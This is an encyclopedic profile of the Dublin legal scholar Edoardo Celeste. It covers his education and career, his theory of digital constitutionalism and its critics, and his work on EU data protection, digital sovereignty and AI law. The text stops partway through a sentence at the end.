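# Edoardo Celeste: education, career and work on digital constitutionalism

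## Who is Edoardo Celeste, and how did he come to teach law in Dublin?

Edoardo Celeste is an Italian-trained legal scholar and Associate Professor of Law, Technology and Innovation at Dublin City University (DCU). He specialises in EU and comparative digital law. According to his DCU staff profile, he works on digital rights, data protection, online platform regulation and digital sovereignty, meaning a state's or the EU's claim to control the data, infrastructure and technology it depends on. He is best known for a theory of "digital constitutionalism".

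Constitutionalism is the idea that basic rules must limit power and that the law must protect fundamental rights. It developed around the state. Constitutions divide power between parliament, government and courts, and citizens can go to court if the government infringes their rights. But a social media company can close a user's account or hide a post under terms of service it wrote itself, and a constitution that binds governments usually does not bind the company directly. Celeste uses "digital constitutionalism" to mean the set of values aimed at securing fundamental rights and a balance of powers in the digital environment, whoever holds power there.

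### Rome, Paris and London

Celeste took his first degree, in law, at Sapienza University of Rome from 2010 to 2015, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. The Italian law degree, the *laurea magistrale in giurisprudenza*, is a five-year course that students enter from school. It leads to a master's-level qualification without a separate bachelor's degree, and is the normal route to becoming a lawyer, judge or notary in Italy. He graduated in 2015 with a Prize for Excellent Student, according to the Irish Research Council (2022).

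Celeste studied in Paris and London during his five-year degree in Rome, although short biographies tend to list the three cities as if he had finished in one before starting in the next. In 2013–2014 he took a *maîtrise* in European law at the University of Paris II Panthéon-Assas. (*Maîtrise* is the traditional French name for the fourth year of university study, which now corresponds to the first year of a two-year master's.) In 2014–2015 he took an LLM, or Master of Laws, in intellectual property and information technology law at King's College London. An LLM is a one-year postgraduate degree for people with legal training who want to specialise.

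Celeste began the research he is known for during his LLM in London, according to *A Constitution for Social Media*, Leibniz-HBI's notice for a talk he later gave in Hamburg. His LLM dissertation, "Identikit for an Internet Constitution", won the Dickson Poon Prize for the year's best dissertation on intellectual property and information law. An identikit is a composite portrait that police put together from witnesses' descriptions. In his doctoral thesis, he returned to the idea of a whole assembled from fragments, this time as the tiles of a mosaic.

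His year at King's coincided with the drafting of Italy's Declaration of Internet Rights. In July 2014 Laura Boldrini, president of the Chamber of Deputies, set up a commission led by the jurist Stefano Rodotà, with one member from each parliamentary group and outside experts. The commission published a draft on 13 October 2014 and opened it to public consultation for five months. The final text followed on 28 July 2015. The Nexa Center for Internet & Society, a research centre in Turin, counts Italy as the first European country to introduce an Internet bill of rights.

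An Internet bill of rights is a declaration, usually not legally binding, that proposes rights and principles for the digital society. It borrows the form and vocabulary of a constitution, but its authors have no power to enact one. The Italian example is not typical, because it came from a parliament. Celeste (2023) observes in *Internet Bills of Rights* that many civil society groups have drawn up their own lists of digital rights. Lawyers call such texts "soft law" because they set standards that no court has to enforce. It is fair to ask whether such documents have any effect, and Celeste took roughly that question to Dublin.

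### The doctorate, with stays in Turin and Berlin

In 2016 he began a PhD at University College Dublin (UCD), a different university from the one where he now teaches. His supervisor, TJ McIntyre, also chaired the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland. In 2014 the group's lawsuit had led the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the EU directive on the blanket retention of phone and internet records. Celeste also wrote about bulk data retention, in a 2019 article for the *European Constitutional Law Review*. From 2017 he held a Government of Ireland Postgraduate Scholarship from the Irish Research Council, then the state body that funded individual researchers in every discipline.

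He made two research stays abroad during the doctorate. In May 2017 he was a visiting researcher at the Nexa Center for Internet & Society in Turin, working on digital constitutionalism and Internet bills of rights. The centre suited his research because people there had helped to write one of the documents he was studying. Its co-director, Juan Carlos De Martin, had sat on the Italian commission, and the centre had gathered contributions to the draft declaration during the consultation.

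He stayed longer in Berlin, where he joined the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), an interdisciplinary centre for internet research, in January 2018 as a visiting fellow in its group on global constitutionalism. According to UCD Sutherland School of Law's *HIIG Fellowship*, he planned to work out the thesis's theoretical framework there, explaining why Internet bills of rights had appeared. He was still there in June, when he gave a lunch talk at the institute titled "A constitution for social media?" He returned to the question six days later at the Hans-Bredow-Institut, a media research institute in Hamburg. HIIG's *Edoardo Celeste, Prof. Dr* lists three publications by him from that year, including a journal article on whether social media companies' terms of service, and bills of rights for their users, can serve a constitutional function, and a discussion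 paper that maps constitutional responses to digital technology. In 2020 he contributed a chapter to the institute's volume of essays in honour of the constitutional lawyer Ingolf Pernice.

Celeste was in Berlin when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, began to apply on 25 May 2018. UCD Sutherland School of Law's *News 2018* mentions a post he wrote for the Berlin institute's dossier on the regulation. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, and an organisation needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent, to process it. People can require an organisation to show them the data it holds about them, correct mistakes and, in some circumstances, erase the data. The regulation also applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The heaviest fines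 can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

When a data protection case crosses EU borders, the regulator of the country where the company has its main EU establishment takes the lead. For Google, Meta and several other large American companies, that country is Ireland. A data protection scholar in Dublin therefore works close to the regulator that handles many of the largest cases in Europe.

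Celeste had published five journal articles by the time he left UCD, the earliest in 2017. *Digital Constitutionalism* (2019), the article that set out his theory at length, acknowledges funding from both the Irish scholarship and UCD's law school. UCD issued his thesis, also titled *Digital Constitutionalism*, in January 2020. In it, he argued that Internet bills of rights are part of a wider process by which constitutional values are adapting to digital society. He turned the thesis into a book two years later.

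The thesis won UCD's Dr Máire de Paor Best Thesis Award, according to the Royal Irish Academy's *Edoardo Celeste*. The award is for the best PhD thesis in the whole College of Social Sciences and Law, so law theses compete with work from distant fields. UCD's *Helen O’Shea receives Dr Máire de Paor Award* describes another winner, a psychologist who had studied the brain processes behind imagined movement.

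### Assistant and associate professor

Celeste became Assistant Professor of Law, Technology and Innovation at Dublin City University (DCU) in September 2019, four months before UCD issued his PhD thesis. This order was not irregular, since under DCU's *Academic Titles Policy* (2017) assistant professors use the title "Dr" only "when holding a PhD", which implies that some do not yet hold one.

Three years after he took up the post, the Irish Research Council (2022) named him Early Career Researcher of the Year on 6 December. An independent panel led by Professor Áine Hyland chose him. The Council cited his research on privacy, on mass surveillance and data retention in Europe, and on the constitutional rules that can bind private multinationals such as social media companies. It also mentioned a project on Covid-19 tracker apps. Only current and former holders of the Council's funding can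 win, but the competition covered a broad range of subjects. In his category, the panel also highly commended Madhusanka Liyanage, who works on the security of mobile networks, and Giovanni Di Liberto, who studies how the brain processes speech and music.

He has been an associate professor since October 2023. The title can mislead readers from outside Ireland, and even Irish readers who remember the older titles, because DCU renamed all its academic grades in May 2017. The change brought the names closer to international practice and to those at the other Dublin universities, but left the pay scales as they were.

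| Grade at DCU before May 2017 | Grade since then | Title before the name |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | Assistant Professor | Dr, for holders of a doctorate |
| Senior Lecturer | Associate Professor | Dr |
| Associate Professor | Professor | Prof. |
| Professor | Full Professor | Prof. |

An associate professor at DCU is what Irish and British universities have traditionally called a senior lecturer, an established academic one step above the normal career grade and two below the top. Promotion is competitive. Dublin City University's *Promotion to Associate Professor* (2026) sets out this year's rules, which may differ in detail from those of 2023. Assessors score each candidate on teaching (out of 100), research (out of 100) and service to the university and society (out of 50), and look for sustained achievement in all three. Each faculty can put forward at most five candidates.

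Some institutions nevertheless call him "Prof". The Berlin institute uses "Prof. Dr.", and ADAPT Centre's *Prof Edoardo Celeste*, from an Irish research centre for AI-driven digital content technology, has the title in its heading and "Associate Professor" directly underneath. They are most likely following the looser international habit of calling anyone with "professor" in the job title a professor. There is no sign of a further promotion. In April 2026 Dublin City University (DCU) listed him as an associate professor with the title "Dr", in line with its own convention. *DCU Law and Tech Research Cluster at BILETA 2026*, from the Digital Constitutionalism Network, a group of researchers of which he is a founding member, also uses "Dr" for a paper he gave in Aberystwyth that month. The network still listed him as associate professor in August, but this is weaker evidence than the date suggests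 because parts of its biography are older than DCU's.

He edits the Routledge Series in Digital Law and Governance and is deputy editor of the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, though older profiles list him only as a member of its editorial board. He sits on the executive committee of BILETA, the British and Irish Law, Education and Technology Association. He is also a member of the Royal Irish Academy's committee on ethics, politics, law and philosophy, a position separate from elected membership of the Academy itself.

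### A second EU law in his field

Celeste chairs a European master's programme in law, data and AI. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is now a large part of what a scholar of EU digital law has to teach. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, more than a year after Celeste finished his doctoral thesis. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages.

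The Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, according to their capabilities (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act implementation timeline*, 2025). It bans a few uses. "High-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, are lawful, but their developers and users must meet detailed requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. For some other systems, the main duty is to let people know they are dealing with a machine.

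Commentary on the Act from before the summer of 2026 may give outdated deadlines, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. It postponed the high-risk rules, partly so that companies would have technical standards before they had to comply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The law also added prohibitions. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the start of a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent.

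A company that trains or runs an AI system on personal data has to comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR, and the two can conflict. To find out whether a recruitment tool treats ethnic groups differently, for example, a developer may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which is among the data the GDPR protects most strictly. The 2026 amendments ease this particular conflict by extending the legal basis for certain processing of personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

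## What did his doctoral thesis argue, and how has he answered its critics?

Celeste's doctoral thesis, *Digital Constitutionalism: The Role of Internet Bills of Rights*, deals with much weaker texts than the GDPR or the AI Act. Constitutions have protected rights for centuries, so he asked why parliaments and campaign groups were writing new bills of rights for the Internet and what these could achieve.

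The argument of *Digital Constitutionalism* runs roughly as follows:

1. Lawmakers wrote existing constitutional norms for an "analogue" society, and these norms cope badly with digital technology.
2. New norms are emerging in response, some from states and some from outside them.
3. The responses share a goal, and together they form one process of constitutionalisation on many levels.
4. Internet bills of rights do two jobs in this process. They compensate for gaps in binding law and they stimulate its reform.
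5. The content of the declarations is therefore a test of binding law. It shows where the law suffers from "constitutional anaemia", Celeste's term for a marked mismatch between constitutional norms and social reality.

Most of his critics accept that new norms are emerging, but they dispute that these norms belong to a single constitutional process and that non-binding declarations can change the law.

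### The theory and its definitions

Celeste published the theory in stages. In a 2018 working paper, *Digital Constitutionalism*, he called digital constitutionalism "a declination of modern constitutionalism", probably thinking of the Italian *declinazione*, a variant or particular form. In the January 2019 journal article *Digital Constitutionalism*, he defined it as "the ideology that adapts the values of contemporary constitutionalism to the digital society". He uses "ideology" neutrally, to mean a structured set of values and ideals, not in Marx's sense of beliefs with which people deceive themselves.

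The thesis then applied this framework to Internet bills of rights, and Routledge published the book version in 2022. He later summarised it in *Autour de l’ouvrage d’Edoardo Celeste, « Digital Constitutionalism »* (Celeste, Marketou and Tusseau, 2025), a round table published in a French law journal. There he calls digital constitutionalism a *mouvement de pensée*, a movement of thought. Although his labels have changed, he has held to the view he gave in *Constitutionalism in the Digital Age* (Celeste, 2020) that it is a "necessary evolution" of constitutionalism and not a revolution.

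Celeste's argument relies on a distinction between constitutionalism and constitutionalisation, terms that earlier writers often used interchangeably. He defines digital constitutionalism as a set of values, and constitutionalisation as the process of producing norms that put those values into effect. A constitutional amendment or a court ruling can be part of that process, but is not itself digital constitutionalism.

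Celeste also argues that constitutionalisation begins once people outside the state work out constitutional principles, even if no legislature ever adopts them. On this definition, a campaign group's charter counts as constitutionalisation as soon as the group publishes it. He notes that Claudia Padovani and Mauro Santaniello, who study Internet governance, treat declarations only as a precondition for constitutionalisation.

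He also needed a reason to apply constitutional ideas to companies. He took one from Gunther Teubner, a German legal sociologist who holds that parts of society outside the state can develop constitutions of their own. The method is called "generalisation and re-specification". To generalise, Celeste sets aside the state, where constitutionalism arose, and identifies the functions of constitutionalism as protecting fundamental rights and balancing powers. To re-specify, he applies these functions to the digital environment. Both governments and companies can infringe people's rights there, so digital constitutionalism has to limit both. This gave him a way to resolve a disagreement in the literature. Nicolas Suzor, an Australian scholar of platform governance, had used the term for limits on private power, while Lex Gill, Dennis Redeker and Urs Gasser had at first used it for limits on public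 power.

Celeste describes constitutional law as keeping rights and powers in a relative equilibrium. Digital technology upsets it by giving people new ways to exercise their rights, by creating new threats to those rights, and by giving companies power that constitutions were not written to handle. New norms then emerge to restore the balance. Data protection law, for example, developed from the 1960s, when computers made large databases possible. He compares this process to Newton's third law of motion, in which every action meets an equal and opposite reaction. Taken literally, the comparison is too strong, because a physical reaction is automatic, while a law has to be drafted and passed and may be far too weak. Celeste himself writes only of an "attempt" to restore equilibrium.

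### An example: the right to Internet access

Italy's Declaration of Internet Rights illustrates the argument. Under Article 2, Internet access is a fundamental right of every person, and public institutions should act to overcome digital divides.

Article 21 of Italy's 1948 constitution protects the expression of thought in speech, writing and any other medium, which is broad enough to cover a blog post. But it does not oblige anyone to connect a remote village to the Internet. In Celeste's terms, it is an analogue norm. The freedom to use any medium does little for people who need the Internet to look for work or deal with public offices but have no connection.

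Celeste's 2019 article lists responses at several levels. For example, Greece added a right to participate in the information society to its constitution in 2001. France's Constitutional Council recognised the importance of Internet access in a 2009 ruling, as did Costa Rica's constitutional court in 2010. Brazil put a right to Internet access into an ordinary statute in 2014. Celeste also includes Facebook, whose published principles provided for access to its platform without discrimination.

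Generalisation and re-specification connect the old norm to the new one. The general principle behind free expression is that people should be able to exchange information and ideas. In a society that does much of this online, the principle leads to a right to be connected. In his summary of the book, Celeste explains that this right requires affordable or even free access, without discrimination or unjustified interruptions, and includes education in how to use the Internet. He calls the right to be connected the cornerstone of the system, because people need it to exercise their other rights online.

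The Declaration stated a right to compensate for its absence from the text of Article 21, and Celeste would read that absence as a sign of anaemia. But a missing article is weak evidence that a constitution cannot cope, since judges may reach the same result from general words. The French Constitutional Council, which also had no article on Internet access, derived the freedom to access online services from the freedom of communication in the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man. Diagnosing anaemia therefore requires looking at what courts do with a constitution as well as at the rights it lists.

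The dates fit poorly with the claim that declarations stimulate reform. Greece, France, Costa Rica and Brazil had acted before Italy's commission finished its text in July 2015, so on this right the Declaration followed binding law abroad. Celeste's theory allows for influence in both directions between the different levels, which he calls "communicating vessels", but the claim about reform still needs evidence that declarations influence binding law.

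### Do declarations change the law?

Afroditi Marketou, a public lawyer at Université Paris-Est Créteil who took part in the French round table, argues that those who exercise power over the Internet do not take the declarations into account in their decisions. She also objects to Celeste's view that the declarations' lack of legal force is an advantage because it lets more people take part and try out new ideas. If so, she writes, one might wonder whether the best constitution for the Internet would be one with no force at all.

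The best evidence on the other side comes from Kinfe Yilma of the University of Leeds, another founding member of the Digital Constitutionalism Network. In *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, Yilma (2025) points out that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights took note of the African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms in a 2016 resolution. In 2019 the Commission adopted its own principles on free expression, which covered encryption, a common theme of the declarations. He sees similar traces of the declarations in United Nations resolutions on digital privacy.

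These examples show some influence, but most of the resulting texts are non-binding. It is also hard to separate the effect of the declarations from that of Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance, which set off a wave of new declarations and much of the official activity. Some initiatives failed. In Nigeria, for example, the legislature passed a digital rights bill, but the president did not sign it. So declarations can supply ideas and wording to officials who already have a reason to act, but there is little evidence that they prompt officials to act in the first place.

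### Four approaches to the subject

Celeste gave his fullest answer to his critics in *Conceptual Approaches to Digital Constitutionalism*, a 2025 chapter subtitled "A Counter-Critique". He first sorts the scholarship into four approaches, according to the norms each group of scholars studies. He argues that an objection to one approach may not apply to the others, as the right to Internet access shows.

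| Approach | Norms that scholars study | Example for Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Constitutions and the rulings of constitutional courts | Greece's 2001 amendment |
| Functional and legal | Other laws that do a constitution's work | Brazil's 2014 statute |
| Functional and socio-legal | Norms outside the formal legal system, such as company rules and Internet bills of rights | Italy's Declaration |
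| Holistic | All of these, as parts of one process | All three examples together |

Celeste appears in the table twice. He places his earlier work on social media companies' terms of service in the functional and socio-legal group, and describes his general theory as holistic. The boundaries are not always clear. For example, Italy's Declaration is not law, but it came from a parliament, so it hardly fits the description "beyond the state".

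### Is the concept too vague?

Jane Pereira and Clara Iglesias Keller complain of a "conceptual disarray" that makes the term "digital constitutionalism" less useful for gaining knowledge. Authors have applied it to court rulings, company policies, declarations and even quantum computing. Other critics, as Celeste reports them, find it politically empty. Angelo Golia calls Celeste's neutral notion of ideology "sanitised", and Rachel Griffin wants an openly left-wing version that would limit the power of technology companies.

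Celeste admits that definitions of digital constitutionalism vary. He opens the chapter by describing how, in August 2023, he asked ChatGPT to define the term and received a confident definition with ten key elements. When he reworded the question, he got the answer that the term had no standard definition. But he sees the variety as a sign that scholars from several disciplines are working on a complicated subject, and adds that nobody has produced a single definition of "constitution" or "constitutionalism" either. In a 2024 article, *Digital Constitutionalism*, he wrote that different interpretations of such concepts "rightly" emerge. He asks scholars to state which approach they are defending or attacking, and concedes that supporters should explain better how their work relates to older theories.

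This answers part of the objection. His own definition is reasonably clear, and critics should not hold him responsible for everyone else's. But his holistic theory covers constitutions, ordinary laws, company rules and campaign charters, so he needs to say what it excludes. He requires a norm to aim to protect fundamental rights or balance powers in the digital environment, and a great deal of technology law does that.

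The political objection holds up better. Celeste replies that digital constitutionalism has "a clear ideological positioning" because it carries on the values of contemporary constitutionalism. In 2019 he named democracy, human rights and the rule of law among these. A socialist and a free-market liberal can both accept those values and still disagree about how far to restrict a platform's freedom to do business. Griffin asks which side Celeste takes in that dispute, and he does not answer her.

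Yilma is sympathetic to Celeste's theory but would drop the word "ideology". He argues that it raises the question of whose ideology this is, and suggests a coherence and permanence that the scattered declarations lack. He prefers "discourse", meaning a discussion or debate. That describes the declarations well, but Celeste needs digital constitutionalism to be a set of values, because a debate cannot serve as a standard for judging what companies and governments do.

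Golia also objects that talk of restoring an equilibrium suggests constitutions had kept power in balance before the Internet, when in fact digital technology has reshaped problems that already existed. Celeste replies that the norms of analogue society provided an answer to its problems, even if reality fell short, and that he never meant to describe a constitutional heaven. He had also acknowledged in 2019 that violations of fundamental rights by private actors were not new. The two positions are closer than they first appear, though Golia could still ask whether constitutions ever had an adequate answer to private power.

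### Does it help companies look legitimate?

Facebook used to call its terms of service a "Statement of Rights and Responsibilities". Later it set up the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that decides difficult cases about removing content, and commentators compared it to a supreme court. Pereira and Keller warn of "constitutions without constitutionalism", where a company adopts constitutional vocabulary, users trust it more, and its power grows. Róisín Costello also thinks constitutional language could be harmful in this setting. Both Keller and Costello have edited books with Celeste.

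Celeste agrees that what the companies do is partly marketing. He responds that scholars use constitutional language for a different purpose. They apply constitutional standards developed for states to platforms as a "litmus test" of whether a company is making progress. The Oversight Board, for instance, has external members but remains under the platform's control. He writes that describing a trend towards constitutionalisation does not mean that the process is complete.

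That is a good answer to anyone who accuses him of defending the companies, but it is less convincing about the effects of his vocabulary. Marketou objects that if every use of constitutional language counts as constitutionalisation, scholars can no longer keep a critical distance from companies' descriptions of themselves. This is a real risk because Celeste treats the process as starting early. He classes some company rules as constitutional responses because of what they promise, before asking whether the company keeps the promise. A litmus test must also be able to come out negative, and he does not say what result would count as failure.

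According to Yilma, Costello holds that constitutionalism requires at least structural limits on power, binding rules, clear and non-arbitrary enforcement, and respect for fundamental rights. Costello argues that the companies' initiatives meet only the last of these requirements. Celeste could use the same list to report which requirements a platform meets, without calling the platform's rules a constitution.

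### Does it stretch constitutionalism too far?

Some critics would object even if every company were sincere. Constitutionalism developed to limit the state and base its power on the consent of the people, and a company has no people in that sense. Pereira and Keller fear that wider uses of the term "hollow out and trivialise the idea of constitutionalism itself". Costello would drop the term "digital constitutionalism" and speak of public and private "policy" instead. Yilma, in earlier work, worried about an inflation of rights, since existing constitutions already contain general principles that apply online.

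Celeste first points out that scholars made the same complaints about theories of global constitutionalism, and he calls digital constitutionalism "the new battlefield of old enemies". He is right, but the complaints are no weaker for being old. His better argument is that private rules can perform some of a constitution's functions, even though they will not become constitutions, and that scholars who look only at the state will miss them. He wants norms inside and outside the state to make up for each other's shortcomings, rather than have platforms copy the state.

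The functional argument justifies studying company rules, but it justifies calling them constitutional only if they can restrain the company. A company that writes its own rules can usually rewrite them. When it can, the restraint has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from binding law. Celeste's picture of complementary levels can accommodate this, but the levels are then less equal than the image of a mosaic suggests.

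The objection also bears less on his thesis than one might expect. Yilma cites a survey by Redeker and colleagues in which civil society groups had proposed over two-thirds of the digital bills of rights. These groups use constitutional language to ask for protections, without claiming to have them already. Critics who concentrate on Facebook therefore miss most of the documents that Celeste set out to explain. The declarations would also fail Costello's test because they bind no one, but a demand for constitutional protection does not have to meet the standards of a constitution.

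### Power, and the law behind it

The French journal printed no reply by Celeste to the other participants in the round table, and some of their points fall outside his three categories. Guillaume Tusseau, a professor at the Sciences Po law school in Paris, observes that the book deals mainly with rights and much less with the separation of powers. A platform writes its terms of service, enforces them and decides disputes about them, so it combines the three powers that constitutions keep apart. This is a gap by Celeste's own standard, because his definition gives the balance of powers the same place as rights.

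Tusseau also asks whether constitutionalism helped cause the problem. In the United States, constitutional protection of free speech restrains the government from interfering with what people publish on platforms, which leaves the companies to decide what stays up. More constitutional protection against the state can give companies more power over users, and a theory that aims to limit both state and corporate power has to explain what to do when those aims conflict.

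Marketou similarly argues that technology companies used ordinary law to build their power, through contracts, patents, trade secrets and rules that shield them from liability for users' content. According to Yilma, Petros Terzis, who wrote a polemic against digital constitutionalism in 2024, also thinks its supporters oversimplify how corporations gain and use power. If law helped create this power, changing that law may achieve more than declaring new rights. Marketou prefers specific tools, such as employment status for platform workers and the EU's rules against unfair practices by large platforms.

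Celeste could easily fit these tools into his theory as ordinary laws that serve constitutional functions. But a lawyer could use them all without the theory, so this would not meet Marketou's challenge to show what calling them constitutional adds.

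## What else has he published, with whom, and what does he say about EU law on data and AI?

Since his thesis, Celeste has applied his theory to particular laws and disputes, where he would have to answer Marketou's challenge. He has mostly worked with others. Apart from the book version of his thesis, he wrote or edited all his books with colleagues.

### Whose rules should social media follow?

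In 2018 Celeste published a case note on *Packingham v North Carolina*, in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networks open to children. The ruling stops a state, but not a company, from shutting people out of social media. In *Digital Punishment*, a 2021 article on exclusion from social media, Celeste attributed a "constitutionalising role" to national courts.

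Judges can bring constitutional values into a contract between a platform and a user, but it is hard to predict how they will apply them. In December 2019, a court in Rome ordered Facebook to restore the page of CasaPound, a far-right movement, reasoning that a party without Facebook was largely shut out of political debate. In 2022, after a full hearing, the same court ruled in Facebook's favour.

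*Constitutionalising Social Media* (2022), which Celeste edited with Amélie Heldt and Clara Iglesias Keller, argues that no single institution can bring platforms under constitutional limits, so the response has to come from many sources and at several levels. This is close to Celeste's own holistic approach, although Keller had doubts about the vocabulary.

He wrote *The Content Governance Dilemma* (2023) with Nicola Palladino, Dennis Redeker and Kinfe Yilma. The book examines which standard a global platform should apply in content governance, which means deciding what users may post and what to remove. If the company writes its own rules, a private business sets the limits of free speech for billions of people. Following the law means choosing whose law, because states disagree. International human rights law is the obvious common standard, but states wrote it for states, and it is too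 general for a moderator to apply to a particular post.

Internet bills of rights can supply some of the missing detail. The Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups and academics drew up in 2018, ask platforms to publish figures on removals, tell users why a post was removed and offer an appeal. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty protecting free expression, doesn't mention any of these procedures.

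Facebook Research, the company's funding programme, paid for the project behind this work, "Digital Constitutionalism: In Search of a Content Governance Standard". ADAPT Centre names Celeste as the project's principal investigator, and the four authors used the same title for their chapter in *Constitutionalising Social Media*. Facebook had an interest in which standard scholars would recommend for it, though the grant does not make the chapter's conclusions wrong.

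Celeste, Palladino and Yilma all belong to the Digital Constitutionalism Network, whose website offers a public database of digital rights declarations. The Center for Advanced Internet Studies in Bochum, Germany, paid for the website. Celeste (2025) reports in *Digital Constitutionalism, EU Digital Sovereignty Ambitions* that scholars have collected almost 200 such declarations from a little over two decades. Researchers can use such a collection to check which rights recur and who proposed them, but not whether anyone in power took notice. According to the network, Palladino now sits on the AI Act's Advisory Forum.

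### Data across borders

Data protection raises a different problem of scale, because regulators' powers over the internet mostly stop at their own borders. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that when Google removes a link under the "right to be forgotten", EU law does not require it to remove the link worldwide, but does not forbid a national authority to order this.

In the *German Law Journal* in 2020, Celeste and Federico Fabbrini, a professor of EU law at DCU, saw a risk of imperialism if one legal system imposes its standards on everybody, and a risk of sovereigntism if each system asserts its own power over data. They preferred that liberal democracies bring their data protection laws closer together. They also edited *Data Protection Beyond Borders* (2021) with John Quinn, which deals with the same tension between Europe and the United States. Celeste contributed a chapter on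 digital sovereignty in the EU.

Celeste later developed the second risk into a warning about "digital sovereignism". He says the EU claims digital sovereignty because American and Chinese companies sell most of the digital products and services that Europeans use, and neither country shares the EU's approach to rights. He accepts the claim as long as its purpose is to protect fundamental rights. If only economic ambitions support it, he considers it protectionism and calls it digital sovereignism.

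A government might require hospitals to keep patient records with a European cloud provider. This could protect patients, because American law can oblige an American company to hand over data it stores abroad, but it would also give contracts to European firms. Most real policies will have similarly mixed motives, and a government that wants to help its own industry has a strong incentive to justify its policy in terms of rights. Celeste's distinction is therefore more useful for examining what a measure does than for judging why a government adopted it. In this example, one would ask whether encrypting the records, with the hospitals holding the keys, would protect patients equally well.

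He applied the warning to Britain in "Brexit and the risks of digital sovereignism", his chapter in *Data Protection and Digital Sovereignty Post-Brexit* (2023), which he co-edited with Costello, Edina Harbinja and Napoleon Xanthoulis. Leaving the EU allowed the UK to rewrite its data protection law, but personal data flows freely from the EU only while the European Commission considers British protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. The more the UK changes its law, the more it puts that free flow at risk. This matters on the island of Ireland, where a hospital in Derry may treat patients from Donegal, across the border. Celeste also led the Cross-Border Data Protection Network, funded by the Irish Research Council and the UK's Economic and Social Research Council.

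### The EU writes its own bill of rights

Celeste looks to the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles for the rights that would separate sovereignty from sovereignism. The presidents of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council signed it on 15 December 2022. It contains 24 articles and 51 political commitments, but it is not binding.

The drafting history is relevant to the dispute over whether Internet bills of rights influence officials. Before the Commission published its draft declaration in January 2022, its research service analysed thirty earlier declarations by bodies ranging from international organisations to local communities. Officials had evidently read the texts that Celeste studies, but the declaration they produced was also non-binding.

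Celeste notes that only five of the Declaration's principles take the form "everyone has the right to", and that all five restate rights from the EU's binding Charter of Fundamental Rights. He finds that only one of them, the right not to be subject to unlawful online surveillance, develops the existing right. The bolder provisions use the weaker "should". Article 3, for instance, says that everyone should have a fast and affordable Internet connection. Celeste regards the right to be connected as the cornerstone of digital rights, so by his own theory this provision ought to have the strongest wording. He still thinks the Declaration is valuable because it makes explicit the principles that already guide EU legislation.

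The most important of these is that technology should serve people. Celeste and Giovanni De Gregorio, another scholar of digital constitutionalism, had called this idea "digital humanism" in a 2022 article on the "constitutional message" of the GDPR. The regulation's preamble says that the processing of personal data "should be designed to serve mankind". Article 1 of the Declaration puts people at the centre of the digital transformation. The Council widened the text to cover everyone living in the EU, not just EU citizens.

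Celeste calls the Declaration the "manifesto" of EU digital sovereignty and proposes using its rights and principles to test whether particular sovereignty policies are legitimate. This is his best reply to Marketou, although he does not present it as one, because it gives the constitutional reading a practical use in limiting what the EU may do in the name of sovereignty. The test is flawed, however, because the preamble includes "digital sovereignty in an open manner" among the EU's guiding values, so a policy's defenders can cite the Declaration for the thing they have to justify.

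He also applies the warning to the EU. The Declaration's preamble calls for the Declaration to be promoted in trade relations and international organisations. Celeste argues that digital sovereignty concerns data and technology with some link to the EU, whereas this ambition extends to parts of the digital world with no such link, and that critics could call it sovereignism too. He concludes that the EU must take its own values seriously if it is to export its model without being accused of "normative colonialism".

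### The environmental cost

*Digital Sovereignty and the Green Transition* (2025), which Celeste edited with Tamara Alvarez Robles, Gaël Depoorter and Tamara Favaro, addresses the conflict between the EU's digital and environmental goals. If the EU wants its own data centres and chips, it will also need the electricity and minerals to make and run them. The EU calls its digital and green plans "twin transitions", and for years the Commission tended to assume that each would help the other.

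His main collaborator on the subject is Alba Perez Victorio, a graduate of the master's programme he chairs. With Alberto Quintavalla of Erasmus University Rotterdam, they called the twin transitions an "oxymoron". *Greening AI?* (Perez Victorio, Celeste and Quintavalla, 2024) argues that EU law on AI has concentrated on privacy and consumer protection and tended to neglect the energy and rare materials that AI consumes. The AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption, but it leaves most other environmental measures to voluntary codes.

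In 2021 the European Parliament called for the Charter to include a right to a healthy environment. In *Eco-Digital Products and Services*, Perez Victorio and Celeste (2025) ask whether the last chapter of the European Declaration, which deals with sustainability, created a new right. They conclude that the Declaration contains a principle, not a right, again because its articles use the word "should".

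They also show that the principle became weaker during drafting. The aim in the first version of Article 23 was to "minimise" the environmental and social impact of digital products, but in the final version it is to "mitigate" that impact, which only requires reducing it to some extent, not as far as possible. A phone maker could mitigate a phone's impact by slightly cutting its factory's energy use, even if the owner still couldn't replace the battery. Article 24, on information for users, became stronger. The draft covered energy use and environmental impact, and the final text added how long a product lasts and whether it can be repaired, which helps people both before and after they buy it.

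Perez Victorio and Celeste call the Declaration's approach here "normative retrofitting". EU and national laws already contained scattered rules on repair, waste and energy labels, and the Declaration later stated the principle that connects them. The two authors doubt that it can fully reconcile the two transitions, since even well-designed digitalisation may harm the environment. They also discuss "digital sobriety", the idea of using less technology.

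In 2026 they gave the subject a name, "eco-digital constitutionalism", in the journal *Global Constitutionalism*. It joins digital constitutionalism to environmental constitutionalism, the older movement to protect nature through constitutions. Digital Constitutionalism Network's *New publication spotlight* describes a typology of three digital sustainability principles, all from the Declaration:

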